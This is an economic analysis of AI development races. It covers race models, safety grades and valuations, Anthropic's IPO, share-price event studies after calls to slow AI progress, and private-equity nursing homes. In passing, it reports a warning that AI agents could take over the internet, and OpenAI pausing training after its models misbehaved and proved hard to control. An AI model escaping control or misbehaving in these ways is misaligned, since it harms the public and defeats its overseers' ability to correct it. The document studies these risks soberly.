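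Extra money makes AGI arrive sooner whether there are more or fewer than four firms, because firms spend some of it on speed. With fewer than four firms, each expects to gain from the race. Reaching AGI sooner makes that expected gain worth more, so a firm has more to lose by ending the race recklessly and moves some of its effort to safety. With more than four firms, each expects to lose from the race, and extra money brings that loss closer. Each firm then becomes keener to win before another firm ends the race. The table shows what happens when every firm's resources grow tenfold, which raises the rate at which a firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed from 6% to 60% a year.

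| Firms | Risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, before | After | Average wait for AGI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 26 years | 3.0 years |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 8 | 35.3% | 36.6% | 5.9 years | 0.6 years |

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms has the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describe. If eight firms shared the resources that the two richer firms have, the risk would rise from 27.6% to 36.0%, and AGI would take 2.3 years instead of 3.0.

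With eight rich firms, the race costs each of them $98 billion on average. Each stays in because dropping out while the others carried on would cost it $172 billion. It would still suffer any catastrophe but could no longer win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a different kind of model, also finds a "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as possible despite expecting to lose money. It argues that well-designed private liability could deter firms from doing this.

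In the two-firm case, more capital makes AGI safer when it arrives but also brings the danger forward. The chance of a catastrophe within five years rises from 5% to 22%. Anyone who expects safety research to keep improving in the meantime should care about this five-year risk at least as much as about the risk when AGI arrives.

Investors who favour one developer can make it more careful and its rivals less careful, even if the investors have no preference for aggressive developers. Suppose four firms each have an arrival rate of 30% a year if they spend everything on speed, and investors double one firm's resources. With more resources, the favoured firm can be safer, and it puts 30.7% of them into speed instead of 33.3%. Its rivals raise their share to 34.1%. The overall risk falls slightly, to 32.8%, and the average wait falls from 2.5 years to 2.0.

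### When firms can react to each other

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, to gain first-mover advantages, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's deployment. Waiting could be attractive for a company selling an ordinary AI product, but much less so if arriving second means losing the market.

Firms may also restrain each other if they can see what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than racing. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability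 advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does.

In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the danger is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger and the firms race. If λ is above 0.5, both would do better by pacing together.

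They may still race, because a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, which is 1.0. When the danger is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1.0, racing is no longer stable. At a danger of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm (per unit of current profit) and racing together is worth 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh also calculated what happens if a firm with a small lead slows down until a determined racer catches up. The leader gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing, so it races too.

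Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because if rivals see a new model only after a delay L, a cheating firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

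### How large each pressure is

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the separate pressures to race. The model follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, so each month of delay usually reduces the danger.

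Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it, and calls the answer its hurdle. For N developers the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers it comes to 8.3% a month, in three parts:

- Impatience adds 0.25 points, because money is worth less if it arrives later.
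- The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. A one-year head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

If a rule set the same research share for all three developers, its hurdle would be only 0.25%. One of them would win the prize whatever their shared speed, and the rule would take all of the danger into account.

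| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

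The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the κ that made them do so. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that spending impatience and the externality don't explain, including any racing that real developers do out of habit, pride or a wish to build the technology first.

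The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap, because developers who count only a third of the danger give every other reason to hurry three times as much weight. The average across the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the developers choose the assumed speed.

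If all developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also spend more on capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule would reduce it to 4% with the same safety spending.

### An experiment on falling behind

In these models, firms calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people play a race for money. Players competed in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, choosing Safe moved a player one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

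The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their risk preferences, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not significantly predict their choices in the race.

The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 players was imitation. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

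The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the researchers estimated that a lead instead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. They found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

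The experiment is weak evidence of what a board would do with billions of dollars at stake. The players had no investors or colleagues and put only themselves at risk, so the experiment measured tolerance of commercial risk, not of external harm. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that a cautious person will behave cautiously in a race. A chief executive who reacts to a rival's early release as these players reacted to an Unsafe move might hurry regardless of their own temperament or that of their investors.

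### Replace the investors

The claim about capital markets depends on what would happen if cautious investors replaced bold ones, either at one developer or at all of them. The result differs a lot between models.

| Model | Bold owners everywhere | Cautious owners at one firm | Cautious owners everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, leader 0.2 ahead | 80% risk | 80% if it leads, 60% if it is the runner-up | 60% |
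| The invented example, four firms | 33.3% risk | 31.3% | 23.0% |
| Fudenberg and Koh, two level firms, danger of 0.4 | Both race | Both race | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Gan, three developers | 75% risk | Roughly 65% | 49% |

In the first row, caution means an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, since dislike of risk alone changes nothing. An investor would have that enmity if a rival's safe win were worth half as much to them as their own firm's, for example because they owned shares in the rival. How badly the runner-up wants to win limits the leader's safety level, so cautious owners at the leading firm make no difference. Cautious owners at the runner-up double the safety level the leader can sustain, from 0.2 to 0.4. On this model, someone buying shares to make a race safer should buy them in the company that is behind.

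In the invented example, suppose that cautious owners value wealth by its square root, like the founder earlier, and that each firm has an arrival rate of 30% a year if it spends everything on speed. The prize would triple a firm's value from $500 billion to $1,500 billion but raise a cautious owner's satisfaction by only 73%, so losing the existing business weighs more heavily. If only one of the four firms is cautious, risk falls by about a fifth as much as it would if all four were. Caution also lowers the threshold from four firms to about 2.7. Four cautious owners would therefore each expect the race to be worth less than nothing, but they would still take part.

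To apply Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose cautious owners count a disaster twice, because it would also destroy other assets of theirs worth as much as the firm, so they treat a danger of 0.4 as 0.8. If only one firm has such owners, the other still prefers to race. That rival determines how far capability gets ahead of safety, so the cautious firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, and it races too. If both firms have such owners, pacing becomes possible, though they could still end up racing if each expected the other to.

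In Gan's model, the prize is worth three times a developer's other business, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a developer that survives and loses. Measured by the square root of wealth, the winner is only twice as well off, and the prize's share of final value falls from 50% to 25%. Gan ran the model with a 25% share and got a 49% risk of catastrophe. If only one developer were cautious, rough interpolation between Gan's results suggests that it would use about 4% of its computing power for capability research, while its rivals would cut back only slightly. Greater patience would have much less effect than a dislike of risk. Even if all three developers had perfectly patient owners, the hurdle would fall only from 8.3% to 7.5%.

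So rivalry weakens the effect of investors' appetite for risk without removing it. If one developer finds more cautious investors, the race changes only a little, but a shift in appetite across the whole market could change it a lot. This depends on shareholders having something to lose besides the race. If a developer had no other business, losing the race and suffering a catastrophe would both leave its shareholders with nothing, so their dislike of risk would not slow it down.

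Investors' holdings could matter even more than their appetite for risk. If the same people owned equal shares of all three developers in Gan's model, and the developers acted in their owners' interest, the owners would gain nothing when one developer took the prize from another. Each developer would also take into account all the danger it added. The owners would choose the common rule's speed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%, compared with 49% under separate, risk-averse owners. The investors that back both OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit this description, because their stakes are unequal.

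## Compare funding and share prices with safety conduct

Prices can show whether investors have paid more for aggressive developers. Funding rounds and IPOs show what investors will pay for a whole company, and share prices show how that amount changes when a developer slows down or its leaders say it should.

### Funding beside safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded three of the six developers below.

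| Company | Valuation | Capital | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | About $1,900bn (October 2026) | Held $100.8bn in cash after its June 2026 IPO | D (for xAI) |
| Anthropic | About $1,750bn (November 2026) | Has raised about $235bn in all | C+ |
| OpenAI | $1,250bn (November 2026) | Raised at least $133bn in 2026 | C+ |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32bn (April 2025) | Had raised about $3bn | None |
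| Mistral | €11.7bn (September 2025) | Raised €1.7bn in that round | None |
| Thinking Machines | $12bn (July 2025) | Had raised about $2bn | None |

The figures for the three smaller companies date from 2025, and such figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic was worth about $350 billion when Nvidia agreed to invest in late 2025, according to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien im Sinkflug* (2026). That was a fifth of its value a year later.

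SpaceX's valuation is an estimate based on its share count and share price. ARY News' *SpaceX shares fall as post-IPO frenzy loses steam* (2026) put the company at $2.52 trillion in June, when a share cost about $191, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The shares closed at $159.31 on 21 October, according to UDN's *美股收盤／SpaceX財報替AI股打氣…費半大漲2% 美超微飆近一成*, and fell 9.1% the next day. The cash figure comes from The Standard's *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as megacap tech drags; Iran developments watched*.

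The direction of the correlation in the table depends on how one values SpaceX's AI division. That division has the worst safety grade, and SpaceX is the most valuable of the three companies, which fits the claim about capital markets. But SpaceX also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. In September, analysts at Morgan Stanley valued those businesses at about $126 a share, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *周四美市盘前反弹 聚焦SpaceX在AI波动中防御力*. The share price was then $150.88, which left about $25 a share, or roughly $330 billion, for AI. On that figure, the developer with the worst grade is worth the least of the three. The same analysts thought the AI business should be worth about $165 a share, or $2.2 trillion, which would make it the most valuable.

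Even if everyone agreed on the valuations, three graded companies would be too few to show whether safety grades and valuations are related. Two have the same grade and one has a lower grade, so the lower-graded company would have the lowest valuation one time in three by chance. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of revenue. A model with a baseline, a revenue effect and a safety effect has three unknowns, so it will normally fit three companies perfectly whether or not it is true. Adding Alphabet and Meta would enlarge the sample, but their valuations mostly reflect advertising.

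*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic's November valuation is 54 times its annualised first-half revenue. OpenAI's multiple is 31, based on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The gap may not reflect a premium for caution, because the two multiples use different periods and Anthropic was growing very fast. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $14 billion, up from an average of $8.1 billion a quarter in the first half, its multiple would also be 31.

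Comparing developers with similar revenue has a drawback too. If business customers prefer a supplier they trust, caution raises revenue, and investors pay for that revenue. Aggression is rewarded the same way if a rushed release brings in customers. Holding revenue constant removes both rewards and leaves only the extra that investors pay for the conduct itself. That is closer to a measure of investors' tastes, but it omits much of what determines which developers get funding.

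Money could also be a cause of good safety grades rather than a result of them. A rich developer can hire safety researchers, pay outside testers and publish the documents that graders look for. The grades came out almost a year before the latest valuations, so the newest funding can't have improved them, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already worth hundreds of billions of dollars when the grades came out. Money could also make a developer less safe if the developer has promised its suppliers more than it can pay without rapid growth.

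Two former OpenAI executives raised billions for ungraded companies before either had a product to sell. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, while Mira Murati's Thinking Machines planned ordinary products. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at nearly three times as much as Thinking Machines, so a promise to forgo years of sales doesn't put off every investor. The promise may not have attracted investors either, since Sutskever is one of the best-known researchers in the field and the companies had released so little that investors had hardly any conduct to judge.

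### Anthropic's IPO as a counterexample

Anthropic's IPO is the strongest apparent evidence against the claim that capital markets favour aggressive AI developers. The company has built its reputation on safety, and two months before the IPO its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

Demand for the shares was very high. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of them for individual investors. Stan reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising about $81 billion. The final figure of $93.5 billion is 15% higher. The option that lets banks sell extra shares when an IPO goes well is usually 15%, so they probably used it in full.

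On 19 November, the first day of trading, Anthropic's share price rose as much as 34% and closed just above $97, 17% above the offer price. The main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. Buyers at the offer price gained nearly $16 billion on paper by the close, so Anthropic could probably have charged more.

A gain of that size is fairly normal. American IPOs since 1980 have risen by an average of a little under 20% on their first day, according to the economist Jay Ritter, though very large ones tend to rise less. Banks often set the price low to make sure they sell every share, so the first-day rise is a weaker sign of investors' enthusiasm than the size of the offering is.

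SpaceX's IPO is a useful comparison because the AI developer it owns has a much worse safety grade, a D. SpaceX sold shares at $135 in June, and within days they had closed at about $202. By 28 July they were about 20% below the offer price (Avcioglu, 2026, *SpaceX shares fall 20% below IPO price, erase $1.2T in market value*). Investors therefore rushed to buy shares in SpaceX as well as in the developer graded C+, though the rush for SpaceX lasted a few weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he is right, almost any leading developer's shares would have sold well.

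The natural reply to the counterexample is that investors wanted growth and frontier capability, and accepted the caution that came with them. This is quite plausible, because few companies of any size have ever multiplied their sales so quickly, and a profit-seeking investor would want such a company whatever its views on safety. Investors were also not deterred by a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of it came from a one-off charge.

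The IPO rules out the strong claim that investors refuse to fund a developer whose leaders openly put safety first, but not the weaker claim that they would have paid more for an equally successful company that cared less about safety. It also doesn't show how investors would respond if Anthropic's caution cost them a lot of money. The company weakened its main safety policy in February 2026 and called for a slowdown in September, so people on either side can cite something it did before it raised the money.

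### How an event study works

Companies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of safety conduct. An event study avoids some of this problem by following the same company from one day to the next. Andrews and Farboodi used this method to examine bond yields around the release of AI models.

The researcher first picks an event that investors didn't expect and a short window around it, often one to three trading days. Next comes an estimate of how the share would have moved anyway. From daily prices over several earlier months, the researcher works out a and b in the equation

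expected return = a + b × market return

where b is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a sensitivity of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. For a single day, a is usually close enough to zero to ignore. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, so it is the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain.

The last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary fluctuations. An abnormal fall of 3% would be remarkable for a water company but quite common for a young technology company.

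The method measures only surprises. If investors already expect a developer to delay a model, its share price will have fallen before the announcement and may not move on the day. The method also attributes price changes caused by any other company news during the window to the event.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies must improve AI models more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.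 Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed with Amodei.

Markets reopened on Monday 14 September. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest backers, closed down 10.72%, while Japan's Nikkei 225 index lost 0.81%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026). If SoftBank's market sensitivity were 1.5, an illustrative figure, its expected return would have been −1.2% (1.5 × −0.81%) and its abnormal return −9.5%.

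The result changes little with the assumed sensitivity, from −9.9% at a sensitivity of 1 to −8.3% at 3. The choice of index introduces another small error, because SoftBank's fall was the main reason the Nikkei fell. If SoftBank made up 5% of the index, the rest of the index lost only about 0.3%, and the abnormal return was −10.3%.

The fall was large but not unique. If the part of SoftBank's daily movement that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 3.5%, a figure also chosen for illustration, a drop of 9.5% is 2.7 standard deviations. Mint called the fall SoftBank's steepest one-day decline since late June, so less than three months earlier the shares had fallen at least as much in one day without any essay from Amodei.

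The table uses the same sensitivity of 1.5 for American shares and compares them with the S&P 500, which fell 0.48%. The closing prices, including the only one for SpaceX, come from 정 (2026), in *[서울데이터랩] 미국 증시, 반도체 급락에 일제히 하락 마감…다우 0.29%↓*, an article that the newspaper drafted partly with AI. Its other main figures match those in etnet's *美股三大指數跌，AI「減速」憂慮拖累晶片股下跌，10年期美債息一度升穿5厘*.

| Share or index | Change at the close, 14 September | Abnormal return |
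|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.72% | −9.5% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.86% | −5.1% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | −2.6% |
| SpaceX | −2.02% | −1.3% |
| Amazon | −1.26% | −0.5% |
| Microsoft | +1.97% | +2.7% |
| Meta | +2.71% | +3.4% |
| Alphabet | +3.22% | +3.9% |

Closing prices matter because many of the day's reports appeared before trading ended. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that Meta was down more than 1.4% in early trading, but it closed up 2.7%. SoftBank fell as much as 13.2% in Tokyo.

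The length of the window matters just as much. On the Tuesday, Nvidia regained 0.57% and SpaceX lost another 3.15%, according to 정 (2026), in *[서울데이터랩]미국 증시, 기술주 약세에 일제 하락 마감…반도체 지수는 소폭 상승*. On the Wednesday, SpaceX rose 5.15%. A two-day window would show an abnormal loss of nearly 4% for SpaceX. Over three days, its price was almost unchanged while the S&P 500 fell 1.4%, so a three-day window would show an abnormal gain.

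A researcher should also treat the eight rows as closer to one observation than to eight separate tests, because the same news moved all these shares at the same time.

### Other causes of the falls

In an interview published that Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) points out that this could delay a large inflow of cash for SoftBank and other early investors. SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI was due to approach $65 billion by October, according to Mint, and it had arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its stake.

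An event study of SoftBank can't separate the effect of the essay from that of the postponed IPO, because no market opened between the two. Nvidia's shares fell much less, and it was much less exposed to OpenAI's IPO, since a stake of up to $30 billion is small for a company worth trillions. But Nvidia sells chips to the developers that were talking about slowing down, so expected chip sales are a separate confounder for its share price.

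Almost every report partly blames rising borrowing costs. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% that Monday for the first time since 2023, and traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits and raise costs for heavy borrowers.

But the day's rise in yields was tiny. The ten-year yield stood at 4.98% during Asian trading, against 4.95% the previous Thursday, according to ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026), and it ended the day at about the same level. Investors had known about high rates for weeks. The Vindicator's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, which would be odd if higher borrowing costs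 had driven the day's losses. Interest rates can explain some general weakness, but probably very little of a 10% fall in one company's shares.

SoftBank's existing debt matters more than the day's change in rates, because debt magnifies the effect on shareholders of any change in the value of a company's assets. If a company has $100 billion in assets and $30 billion in debt, a 7% fall in the value of its assets reduces shareholders' equity by 10%. If half of those assets were OpenAI shares and nothing else changed in value, the fall would imply that investors had marked OpenAI down by 14%. Nobody can convert SoftBank's share price into a value for OpenAI without knowing these proportions for SoftBank. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default reached a three-year high the same week, according to Lianhe Zaobao, so some investors were worried about SoftBank's ability to repay its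 lenders as well as about OpenAI's value.

Demand for chips best explains the pattern across American companies. Shares fell furthest at companies that supply AI developers with chips, equipment and electricity, while shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy these things, rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an explanation for the split from Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson. If progress slows, the big buyers can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. Their profits would hold up, but their suppliers would lose sales.

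Two other days in 2026 support this explanation. On 22 June the chip index reached a record high while Alphabet fell 6.1% and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon fell between 2.3% and 4.3%. A fund manager told Reuters that investors were distinguishing between companies that receive the money and companies that spend it. The pattern on 14 September was nearly the reverse, as one would expect if investors thought spending would fall.

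The second day shows that chip shares can fall this far for other reasons, so a large fall in them is poor evidence of how investors feel about safety. 박 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 기술주 급락…반도체지수 6.7% ↓*, reports that the chip index lost 6.7% and the S&P 500 lost 1.21% on 22 October, and links the falls to doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. With a sensitivity of 1.5, the index's abnormal return was −4.9%, almost the same as on 14 September, the Monday after the essay. Meta and Alphabet also fell on 22 October, whereas the biggest spenders gained on 14 September.

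Those gains may also have come from investors expecting Meta's rivals to weaken. Dan Ives, a technology analyst whom Roytburg quotes, argued that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If so, investors were rewarding companies that they expected not to slow, as we would expect if capital markets favour aggressive developers. Lower data-centre spending would also raise Meta's share price, and we can't tell from one day's prices how much each contributed.

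### Why an industry-wide fall is the wrong test

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are each worth $1,000 billion, and investors care only about profit. Both developers agree to a pause that delays all their future profits by a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the value of each falls to $909 billion. This industry-wide fall in share prices reflects the delay in profits and doesn't show that investors prefer recklessness, since they still value the two developers equally.

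Amodei's essay called for this kind of collective slowdown, so we could learn little from the reaction to it about how investors choose between developers. No developer had stopped training either, which made Luria doubt that the slowdown was real. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American housing before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. An investor who agreed with Burry might have sold AI shares that Monday because he thought the industry was running out of customers, without objecting to safety.

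Others may have sold because they believed the warnings. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar told the Associated Press (in a report carried by ABC News) that SoftBank's shares probably fell because regulators might slow AI down, and perhaps also because developers might lose control of more models. News that a product is dangerous lowers the value of the company that makes it, even if its investors would welcome more caution. finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reports that shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose 12% to 14%, which suggests that many investors took the danger of AI-driven attacks seriously.

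A test of whether investors favour aggressive developers would have to compare developers' share prices after one of them slows down alone. If the careful developer's shares fell 15% and its reckless rival's rose 5%, the 20-percentage-point gap would measure how much investors expected caution to cost. That would be strong evidence for the allocation link, since capital would be moving towards the developer that kept going. It still wouldn't show an appetite for risk, because a risk-averse investor who expected the careful developer to lose its customers would also sell.

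### When OpenAI slowed on its own

OpenAI slowed down more than once in the summer and autumn of 2026 while its rivals mostly carried on. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's "Path to Astra". By 25 September it had paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

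These are much closer to the right kind of event, but OpenAI has no public share price. The nearest substitutes are the share prices of its listed backers, which often move in different directions. On 14 September Microsoft rose 2.0% and SoftBank fell 10.7%, though both own large stakes in OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet own similar stakes in Anthropic, and one fell 1.3% while the other rose 3.2%. The backers' other businesses had more effect on their share prices than their stakes in the developers did.

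SpaceX is also a poor stand-in for xAI because it has rocket and satellite businesses and, according to UDN, sells computing power to Anthropic and Google. If only Anthropic slowed down, SpaceX might gain as the owner of a rival but lose as a supplier.

28 September was the first trading day after most of the press had covered the pause, and also the day of the report about GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%* reported that Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, was down about 2% during trading, and Meta, a competitor, was down nearly 4%. If investors had expected OpenAI's customers to move to its competitors, Meta should have done better than Microsoft. But Meta had risen nearly 13% the week before, and NDTV Profit attributed the day's falls to investors cashing in recent gains and worrying about high valuations. Nvidia, which also backs OpenAI, rose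 after announcing that it would buy back up to $150 billion more of its own shares. These prices are from the middle of the session, so some of the movement may also predate the report. With so many other possible causes, the day's prices give no real evidence in either direction.

Better price data might not help much, because the effects of a short pause are probably too small to detect. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all of a developer's profits by two weeks lowers its value by about 0.4%. If OpenAI made up a third of SoftBank's value, SoftBank's shares would fall by roughly 0.1%. With daily fluctuations of 3.5%, a researcher would need to see a move of about 7% to be reasonably confident that it wasn't chance. That would require a 21% fall in OpenAI's value, and even a three-month delay would lower it by only 2.4%. An event study of SoftBank's shares could detect a pause only if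 investors thought it would make OpenAI permanently lose a large part of its market.

The pauses are also weak evidence because OpenAI announced them after its models had misbehaved. Investors learned at about the same time that the company was being careful and that its models were harder to control than they had thought. A fall in a backer's share price could be a response to either piece of news, and an unchanged price could mean that the two cancelled out.

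Private valuations show what investors thought of OpenAI itself, though they are available much less often. In the autumn markdown described earlier, OpenAI raised money at 11% below the valuation it had sought, while investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell 25% from about $2,000 billion. These figures don't establish that OpenAI, which had paused its training, lost less than Anthropic. By the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1,750 billion, only 12% below the earlier estimate, so the difference had almost disappeared. The two falls are also measured from different starting points, OpenAI's asking price and an estimate of what investors were willing to pay for Anthropic.

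Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible, because its shares now have their own daily price and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. The most informative event would be if one company announced a delay as a precaution, with no incident prompting it, while the other kept to its schedule. A researcher could then compare the two companies' abnormal returns. This would avoid most of the difficulties with SoftBank, Nvidia and SpaceX, but two developers and a handful of delays would still be a very small sample.

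## Look at ownership and safety in other hazardous industries

Three graded AI developers are too few to show how owners affect safety, but older industries offer many more cases. Between 2000 and 2017 the United States had about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, and private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. Government records show which patients died, so researchers can compare how death rates changed at homes that were sold and at homes that weren't. Such comparisons can provide a starting estimate of how profit-seeking owners affect safety, which researchers can then adjust using evidence about particular AI developers.

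Most of the studies compare changes rather than levels. Suppose accidents fall from 10 a year to 9 at sites that get a new owner, and from 10 to 7 at similar sites that don't. The sold sites became safer, but they had two more accidents a year than if they had improved as much as the others. Researchers using this method (difference-in-differences) attribute those two accidents to the new owner. That is correct only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sale, so researchers check whether their trends matched beforehand.

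### Private equity in nursing homes

Private equity firms usually sell the companies they buy within three to seven years, and they typically keep 20% of the profits. They borrow most of the purchase price, and the acquired company owes the debt. The earlier arithmetic on debt and profit shares suggests that such owners should be unusually willing to take risks at others' expense.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 4.2 million short-stay nursing home patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In the simple comparison, a buyout raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average risk. The homes also began admitting healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm.

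The researchers used distance to deal with this. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. About 24% of patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived further away. If going to such a home added 2 percentage points to the chance of death, the death rate would be 0.4 points higher on average in the closer group (0.20 × 2). Using the full calculation, which also follows each home over time, the researchers estimated an increase of about 2 points, or 11% of the average death rate. That implies roughly 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

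Staffing explains part of the increase in deaths. After a buyout, front-line nursing hours per patient fell by about 3%, while hours worked by registered nurses, who have more training, rose by about 10%. Registered nurses matter most to very sick patients, which may be why deaths rose by 14% among lower-risk patients but by 8% among higher-risk ones. However, earlier research suggests that the staffing cuts would add only about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of death, so most of the 2-point increase needs another explanation.

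Debt may be one reason quality fell after buyouts. Interest payments rose by more than 200%, and the nursing homes with the heaviest financial obligations accounted for the fall in quality ratings. The Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007, borrowing three-quarters of the price, and four years later sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion. The homes then had to pay rent, and the chain went bankrupt in 2018.

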